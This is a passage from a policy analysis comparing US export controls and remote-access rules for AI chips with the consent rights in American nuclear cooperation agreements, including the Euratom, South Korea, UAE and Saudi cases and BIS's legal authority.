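Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the most important alternative for a buyer outside China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Press reports that September said Huawei hoped to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026.

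On published estimates, a 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800. The total for 200,000 of them is

200,000 × 12,800 = 2.56 billion TPP,

the same as about 71,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Six hundred thousand would equal about 213,000. Nvidia was selling its latest chips by the million in 2025, so Huawei could not have replaced it for foreign customers even if it had exported everything.

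Huawei's exports were much smaller. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but the government distanced itself from the statement within a day or so. Huawei also reportedly offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a few thousand older chips each. Three thousand Ascend 910Cs would have a total TPP of 38.4 million, enough for one sizable data center but not a national industry.

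The United States has also tried to make switching to Chinese chips legally risky. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably designed or produced them with American technology in breach of export rules. A Malaysian operator that replaced American chips with these could therefore face American penalties, even though it bought them from a Chinese company.

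China can respond by using its own position as a supplier. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and related materials, which manufacturers need for products from cars to missiles. In July, as part of a trade understanding, the United States withdrew its requirement that suppliers of chip-design software get licences to sell to China. In November it suspended for a year a new rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, while China suspended some of its own controls. Bargaining power over chips therefore gives BIS less freedom than one would expect from the chip market alone, at least when China itself objects.

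A buyer's government may also reject American chips. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but Chinese customs officials reportedly told importers that the chips were not permitted. The Chinese government apparently preferred to protect domestic producers, even though they could not yet meet demand.

### How soon the operator has to come back

Large cloud companies replace accelerators much faster than utilities replace reactors, but their estimates of how long servers will last differ. For 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. These are accounting periods, and chips can keep working after a company has written off their cost. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and operators were still renting it out in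 2025.

Breakdowns would reduce a stock of chips gradually. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty accelerators or their memory in 54 days. If every one of these had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been about

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) = 9 percent.

An operator that got no replacements would still have 75 percent of its chips after three years and 62 percent after five. The real loss would be smaller because many faults disappear after a restart or repair.

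A reactor without new fuel has to shut down, usually within two years, while a data center without new chips can keep running. But the data center falls behind competitors whose machines do more work for the same electricity. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100. Falling behind may be enough to make the threat of a cutoff effective against a commercial operator that competes on price. The threat is less effective against a customer that wants to train one model and can finish in two months with the chips it already has.

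Stockpiling would further weaken the threat to cut off supply, as India's fuel reserve would have done. A company that expected a cutoff could buy more chips than it needed, although chips, unlike uranium, lose value in storage. A supplier could limit stockpiling by spreading deliveries over several years, so that an operator would have to behave well for longer to receive its whole order.

### Do strict terms drive buyers away?

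American nuclear exporters have long complained that they lose business to countries that attach fewer conditions. Nephew (2020), in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, sets out the argument that strict terms put American companies at a disadvantage against Russia and China, and that once a rival has built the reactor, the United States has less influence over what the buyer does next. On this view, selling on easier terms could do more for non-proliferation than insisting on terms that buyers reject.

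Nephew, a former State Department sanctions official, accepts part of this. He thinks American non-proliferation policy adds to the nuclear industry's difficulties but did not cause its decline. He would have the United States stop insisting that partners permanently renounce enrichment and reprocessing, and rely more on inspections and on sanctions against countries that pursue either activity after signing an agreement. Saudi Arabia's claim that it could buy reactors elsewhere is more credible because Russia and China sell them.

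Nephew also reports critics' reply that easier terms in the past did not keep countries from diverting American help to weapons. The critics add that Russia has its own record of supporting non-proliferation rules, and that buyers care more about financing. Recent sales support the point about financing. Turkey and Kazakhstan, both on Kerr and Nikitin's list of countries with American cooperation agreements, had already accepted American terms when they turned to Russia for reactors. Russia offered to finance and own the Turkish plant, and in Egypt it lent most of the construction cost.

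Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a similar argument about chips. In May 2025 he called American export controls on China a failure and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own products. Developers who learn Huawei's software may stay with it, and Huawei's sales pay for better Ascend chips. This is a serious argument about the long term, because export controls can help create a rival supplier that later makes them useless.

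Evidence from third countries suggests that the United States still has bargaining power as a supplier. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy the United States before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted conditions because they wanted American chips and could not get comparable ones in those quantities from Huawei.

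Nephew compares nuclear conditions with older American restrictions on computers and asks whether rules from the 1970s still make sense after the market has changed. Chip conditions could go out of date much faster than nuclear ones. The United States can demand a lot from foreign data centers as long as Huawei has few accelerators to export, but an operator signing a twenty-year agreement would have to expect Huawei's exports to grow. The terms most likely to last are those a buyer would accept even with a real choice of supplier, such as reporting and a ban on a short list of customers.

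## Whether the host state has to agree: government promises and unilateral rules

South Korea needs American approval to reprocess US-obligated fuel because its government signed an agreement that requires it. The Norwegian operator in the earlier examples has to ask BIS before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company, although Norway's government has made no such promise. The two requests are very different for the host state, though they may look much alike to the American official who receives them. South Korea's duty comes from its own international commitments, while the Norwegian operator's comes from a foreign law that applies to a company on Norwegian territory.

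### What a government's promise changes

A nuclear cooperation agreement fixes its terms for decades, and neither government can change them alone. Modern US agreements usually also keep the main controls in force for as long as the nuclear material stays in the partner's territory, even if the agreement ends.

The chip rules have no expiry date either, and a host state can't end them by giving notice. But BIS can change them at any time, so operators there can't count on them staying the same. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts its rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The remote access rule took effect on the day it was published, and Morrison Foerster note that the public may comment on it until 19 January 2027.

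The legitimacy of the rules is also easier to dispute. Governments broadly accept that a state may regulate its own territory and nationals, but they have often rejected the American claim that a foreign company must follow US law because of where its goods or technology came from.

The best-known dispute concerned a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on supplying pipeline equipment to cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign companies that made the equipment under American licences. The European Community protested that this violated international law. Britain forbade several companies to comply, and France ordered an American manufacturer's French subsidiary to deliver its compressors. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to honour its contract. The United States penalized some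 of the companies that delivered, then lifted the ban in November.

A host government that objected to the remote access rule could try the same thing by ordering its data centers to honor their contracts with Chinese tenants. The operators would have to break either American law or the host country's. Utilities seldom face this conflict under a nuclear consent right, because their governments have already agreed to the restriction and can write it into domestic law.

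Inspectors also need the host government's agreement, since officials may not exercise their powers on another state's territory without permission. IAEA inspectors have that permission under the host state's safeguards agreement. A data center can invite American officials in, but it can't override its own government's objection. When BIS created its now-abandoned approval scheme for foreign data centers in 2024, it planned for consent from both the data center and its government. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that approved data centers might have to allow on-site inspections by US officials, and that some of the information in an application might also be the subject of "government-to-government assurances".

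Governments that disagree about a nuclear agreement can argue as equals. Japan's agreement with the United States provides for consultations and then, if both sides agree, a tribunal of three arbitrators. Such clauses do not guarantee a ruling, and India and the United States never got one in their dispute over Tarapur. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal to another official in the Commerce Department, but the host government has no formal role.

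A Chinese tenant could also sue in the host state's courts if the Norwegian operator cancelled its contract because BIS had refused a licence. A court applying Norwegian law would have to decide whether a foreign agency's refusal excused the operator. If Norway had agreed to the restriction and passed a law to enforce it, the operator would have a much simpler defence.

An agreement can also cover goods that are outside US export law. The UAE's promise not to enrich or reprocess applies to uranium from anywhere. Norway could similarly promise to restrict large rentals of all advanced chips, including any made in China without American technology, even though BIS has no power to require this.

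### Europe's long refusal

Governments can also refuse to promise. The early US agreements with Euratom, from 1958 and 1960, did not give the United States a right to approve reprocessing within the Community. In 1978 Congress made that right a standard condition and told the President to renegotiate, but Euratom at first refused to open talks. American fuel exports to the Community stopped in April 1978 and resumed that summer, after Euratom agreed to talks.

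The Europeans saw no reason to accept new conditions on fuel they had bought under an agreement that still had 17 years to run. Euratom and the IAEA already inspected their civilian plants. France and Britain were also building large reprocessing businesses with customers in Germany, Belgium and elsewhere, and an American veto would have made those investments depend on each new president's policy.

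Congress had allowed exports to Euratom to continue for two years without the new consent right, after which the President could extend the exemption a year at a time. Presidents did so every year from 1980 to 1995. As a result, the United States supplied its largest group of nuclear partners for 17 years on terms it no longer offered to new ones.

The old agreement expired at the end of 1995, and without a new one the United States could not keep exporting reactors and fuel. Both sides had reason to settle, since European utilities wanted American fuel and American companies wanted to keep a large market. They signed a new agreement in November 1995, and it took effect on 12 April 1996.

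The new agreement included the consent requirement but gave advance consent to reprocessing in the Community's civilian programmes. It also treated the Community as a single territory, so a German utility could send US-obligated fuel to France without asking for retransfer approval. The United States got the clause its law required but gave up most of its practical use. This still differed from having no clause, because a government can in principle suspend consent it has given.

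The agreement's first thirty years ended in April 2026. It now continues in five-year periods, and either side can end it by giving six months' notice before a period expires. The current period runs until April 2031, so a government that wants to leave then must give notice by October 2030.

Euratom could hold out for so long because the United States needed its signature. Malaysia and Norway could not hold out against the remote access rule, because BIS could issue it without their signatures. If BIS had asked them to sign, they might well have demanded what Euratom got, a general permission with a right to suspend it. This comparison is an inference from the two histories.

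### The complaint about unequal treatment

South Korea has long complained that the United States treats it worse than Japan. Both are American allies with large nuclear industries and comprehensive IAEA safeguards, but Japan has had advance consent to reprocess since 1988. South Korean politicians who want the same terms speak of "nuclear sovereignty". The comparison with India is even more awkward, because India got advance consent for two plants despite testing nuclear weapons and never joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

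The United States replies that consent depends on the risk in each case. The statute requires officials to judge a reprocessing request by its effect on proliferation, and a plant in one region can create risks that the same plant elsewhere would not. Japan also had a reprocessing plant running before the 1978 law. In a 1992 declaration, South Korea and North Korea agreed that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants, and American officials did not want to undermine the declaration even after North Korea had violated it.

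Other governments object on principle, citing the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. The United States answers that this passage does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and that the treaty does not oblige any supplier to sell without conditions. This answer is legally sound but less convincing on fairness, particularly since India's terms had more to do with American strategy in Asia than with India's record on non-proliferation.

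Chip buyers have a similar complaint, but theirs is about the nationality of companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, where local operators need a licence for new chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. BIS justifies the country licences by the risk of diversion, which explains why it chose Singapore. But a Singaporean company that checks its customers carefully may still wonder why it has to apply when an American competitor in Singapore only needs its supplier to file reports.

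The UAE's nuclear agreement lets it ask for better terms if a neighbour gets them. Singapore has no comparable clause for chips because it has no chip agreement.

### Does BIS have the power to regulate rentals?

If host governments restricted rentals under their own laws, the limits of BIS's authority would matter less. Without such restrictions, the rule depends on the Export Control Reform Act. In its July rule on the UAE, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS summarized the act as authorizing it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS's older guidance treated it as outside the regulations.

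WilmerHale also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. The bill has passed only the House, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. If BIS uses the power it asked for without getting it from Congress, that request will be an obvious problem for it in court.

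BIS can answer that the rule controls the chips, not the service. Congress defined an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If the Norwegian operator stops using 800 H100s for weather forecasting and starts using them to serve a Chinese AI company, BIS can reasonably call that a change of end use. The bill does not disprove this reading, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm or clarify a power an agency already has. The old guidance does not quite disprove it either, since it concerned the service, and the chips were always subject to the regulations.

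BIS's position therefore seems fairly strong when an operator moves its chips to a new restricted use. It is weaker against the operators covered by the 90-day deadline, which only continue to serve existing Chinese customers.

The rule's unusual origin adds to the doubts. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule's origin probably doesn't make it invalid, since BIS did issue it.

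A court may not decide the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary law under which companies challenge agency decisions. A company could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, though courts rarely accept that argument. It could also wait for BIS to impose a penalty and contest that. Most operators will need a BIS licence for their next order, so they have little wish to challenge the agency in court.

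### The claim that some rentals were already illegal

BIS also maintains that an older rule already covered some rentals. Since the agency tightened its chip controls in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023), section 744.23 of the regulations has required a licence to export advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. Many companies understood this to mean that the Chinese entity could not receive or own the chips.

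BIS says in the preamble to the November 2026 rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" in that way. In its view, a company also exports chips "for" a Chinese entity if that entity is behind the purchase or is the data center's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

Suppose that in early 2024 an American supplier sold 5,000 H100s to a new data center in Malaysia, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 3,000 of them. On BIS's reading, the supplier would have needed a licence because the Chinese company would have had 60 percent of the computing power. If the company had planned to rent 2,400, or 48 percent, the supplier would not have needed one on that ground. Readers of the 2023 rule could not have worked out that the threshold was 50 percent, because the phrase BIS is interpreting does not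 include that figure.

A National Law Review article calls this reading retroactive and notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centers "significant but contestable". Garekar reports that renting to Chinese companies "was not illegal" until November 2026, which was the common understanding.

BIS's reading of the words is possible, since someone can buy a machine "for" a person who will use it without owning it. The stronger objection is about notice. The Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that courts should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule if it creates "unfair surprise" for those who relied on the old one. BIS had told companies for years that its rules did not cover computing services, so a company facing a penalty for a 2024 sale would have a good argument.

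Few companies will want to test whether BIS's reading of the requirement is right. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves, which usually reduces the penalty, but a company that does so comes close to accepting BIS's reading. If it stays silent, the government generally has five years to bring a case, so the supplier in the example would be at risk until early 2029.

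The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can announce what its rule has always meant, and companies have to take account of the announcement even if a court might later reject it. A government with a nuclear consent right cannot settle the right's meaning so easily. The United States and India disagreed for decades about the reprocessing clause in their Tarapur agreement, and neither could impose its reading on the other.

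### What BIS expects from governments that have promised nothing

Singapore responded to the remote access rule within hours. In a joint statement that Garekar quotes, two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing with the US authorities "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The ministries also said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to violate other countries' laws, including export controls.

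In the statement, Singapore neither accepts nor rejects the American claim to regulate data centers on its territory, unlike the European governments that resisted American controls in 1982. It offers to cooperate against companies that break the law but doesn't commit to enforcing the rule. Singapore has its own reasons to cooperate, because it is already investigating server sales that may have involved false declarations.

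That investigation shows why a host government might want an agreement too. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. The United States expects help with export controls but has no clear duty to help in return, whereas nuclear cooperation agreements generally bind both sides.

BIS does consider what host governments do. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials reviewing licences for the five named countries will consider the effectiveness of each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions. A Malaysian operator that complies fully can therefore still be harmed if BIS is dissatisfied with Malaysia's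 conduct.

This gives governments a reason to help without asking them to sign anything, but it also leaves them unsure what is required. A nuclear agreement sets out in writing what a partner has promised, while Malaysia has no agreed text that defines adequate enforcement.

The United States relies on companies even when chips are exported to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for exporting certain chips there, including "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" at the company receiving them, to prevent unauthorized remote access. The rule makes the Chinese buyer responsible for these procedures rather than the Chinese government, which would have been very unlikely to agree to enforce American restrictions on its own companies.

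### What the UAE has promised

The UAE government has come closer than any other to making promises about AI chips. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The official text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few paragraphs long. It refers to protecting technology "based on a set of joint commitments" but does not list them. Most of it concerns Emirati investment in the United States and a planned five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which is to meet "robust US security standards".

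The White House said the UAE had committed to aligning its national security regulations more closely with American ones, including "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology", according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said approved Emirati organizations would follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight by both nations' governments", The National (2025) reported.

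Those phrases could describe a strict inspection system or a few meetings a year. The statements do not specify who may enter a data center, what the auditors check, how long the commitments last or what happens after a breach. The framework called for a working group within 30 days. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the framework, according to *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* in the newsletter Middle East AI News. The State Department then said continued access to American chips depended on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

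The UAE compares the AI partnership to its nuclear agreement with the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the partnership the "gold standard" for AI cooperation, the phrase an American spokesman used for the UAE's nuclear terms in 2010. The embassy also presents the partnership as continuing the country's record of protecting American nuclear technology. The comparison fits the UAE's attitude better than its legal commitments. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in the 2009 nuclear agreement, which was published and reviewed by Congress, but no published text commits it to asking the United States before it puts AI chips to a particular use.

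Most of the detailed arrangements the embassy lists come from companies. G42 and Microsoft announced the 2024 Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as part of their partnership, after consulting both governments, although its name suggests a treaty. The embassy describes the agreement's standards on security, export controls and data protection as binding.

G42 is also piloting a monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture, to show American partners in real time who is using its chips. The embassy says the system tracks every workload with cryptography. If it works as described, the United States would have better information about Abu Dhabi's chips than GAO found it had about most American uranium abroad. But Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the system "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably stop providing the information without the UAE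 breaking any published promise, although G42 would then risk losing access to chips.

BIS eased export controls on the UAE in July 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS justified the change partly by the country's commitments to protect American technology. Under the new rule, Emirati government agencies and certain approved companies can receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. A&O Shearman reports that the November rule created a presumption of approval for other transactions in the UAE.

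These benefits still come from an American regulation. BIS chooses the approved companies, and the UAE has no published right to object if BIS removes one. Two of the approved Emirati AI companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. If they become US companies, BIS will have less need for a promise from the UAE. Approval does not override BIS's end-use rules, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with computing power above the Section 744.24 threshold.

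### Saudi Arabia and the abandoned draft

Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI with the United States in November 2025. The White House said the memorandum would give the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The public descriptions do not specify what the Saudi government must do. The known conditions apply to Humain, the Saudi state-backed company that received approval to buy chips the same week.

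The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a long agreement for reactors and a separate safeguards agreement, and Congress got a review period and the chance to vote. AI chips have no equivalent of Section 123, so an administration can offer them under a short memorandum or with no agreement at all, and Congress has no fixed period in which to object.

The Commerce Department briefly considered making host government promises a regular condition of the biggest sales. Press reports in early March 2026 described a draft rule whose requirements rose with the size of the order. For the largest orders, reportedly 200,000 chips or more, the host government would have had to make security commitments, and the rule could also have required investment in American AI infrastructure.

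The draft would have brought chip exports much closer to nuclear practice, because the United States would have needed the host government's agreement before the largest sales. That government could also have bargained over the terms, as Euratom did. But the investment condition had little to do with controlling how the chips were used. A government might have paid for a generous exception to the security terms, or accepted strict terms to save money.

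The department withdrew the draft later that month. The November rule applies to far smaller amounts of computing power and requires assurances from operators rather than governments. BIS would have needed much longer to negotiate with every host state, and some would probably have refused. The threshold of 758 H100s would also have made a separate government agreement for each sale impractical, so to rely on governments, BIS would have needed one general agreement per country, as in nuclear trade.

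The table compares the nine conditions in Section 123 with what host governments have publicly promised about chips. "Partly" means a government has made a general commitment on the subject that lacks the specific terms of the nuclear condition. The chip equivalents are analogies, not a list drawn up by the governments concerned.

| Section 123 condition | Chip equivalent | Has a host government publicly promised it? |
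|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting safeguards on supplied items | Monitoring of exported chips for as long as they are in the country | Partly. The UAE has promised audits and oversight by both governments, with no stated duration. |
| 2. Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | Monitoring of all large AI data centers, including those without American chips | No |
| 3. No explosive or military use | No military use of the chips or of models trained on them | No. BIS has approved the UAE's government agencies to receive chips without a licence. |
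| 4. Right of return | Return of the chips after specified breaches | No |
| 5. No retransfer without consent | No resale or reexport without US approval | Partly. The UAE has promised protections against diversion, but no published text requires its government to obtain US consent. |
| 6. Physical security | Protection of data centers against theft and intrusion | Partly. The UAE has promised physical and cybersecurity protocols at approved organizations. |
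| 7. No reprocessing, enrichment or certain other alterations without approval | No specified use, such as large rentals to restricted-country companies, without US approval | No. BIS imposes this duty on companies. |
| 8. Storage of weapons-usable material only in approved facilities | Large groups of chips only in approved data centers | No. BIS names approved recipients in the UAE under its own rule. |
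| 9. The same controls on facilities and material derived from sensitive technology | The same controls on chips or factories that use transferred American designs | No |
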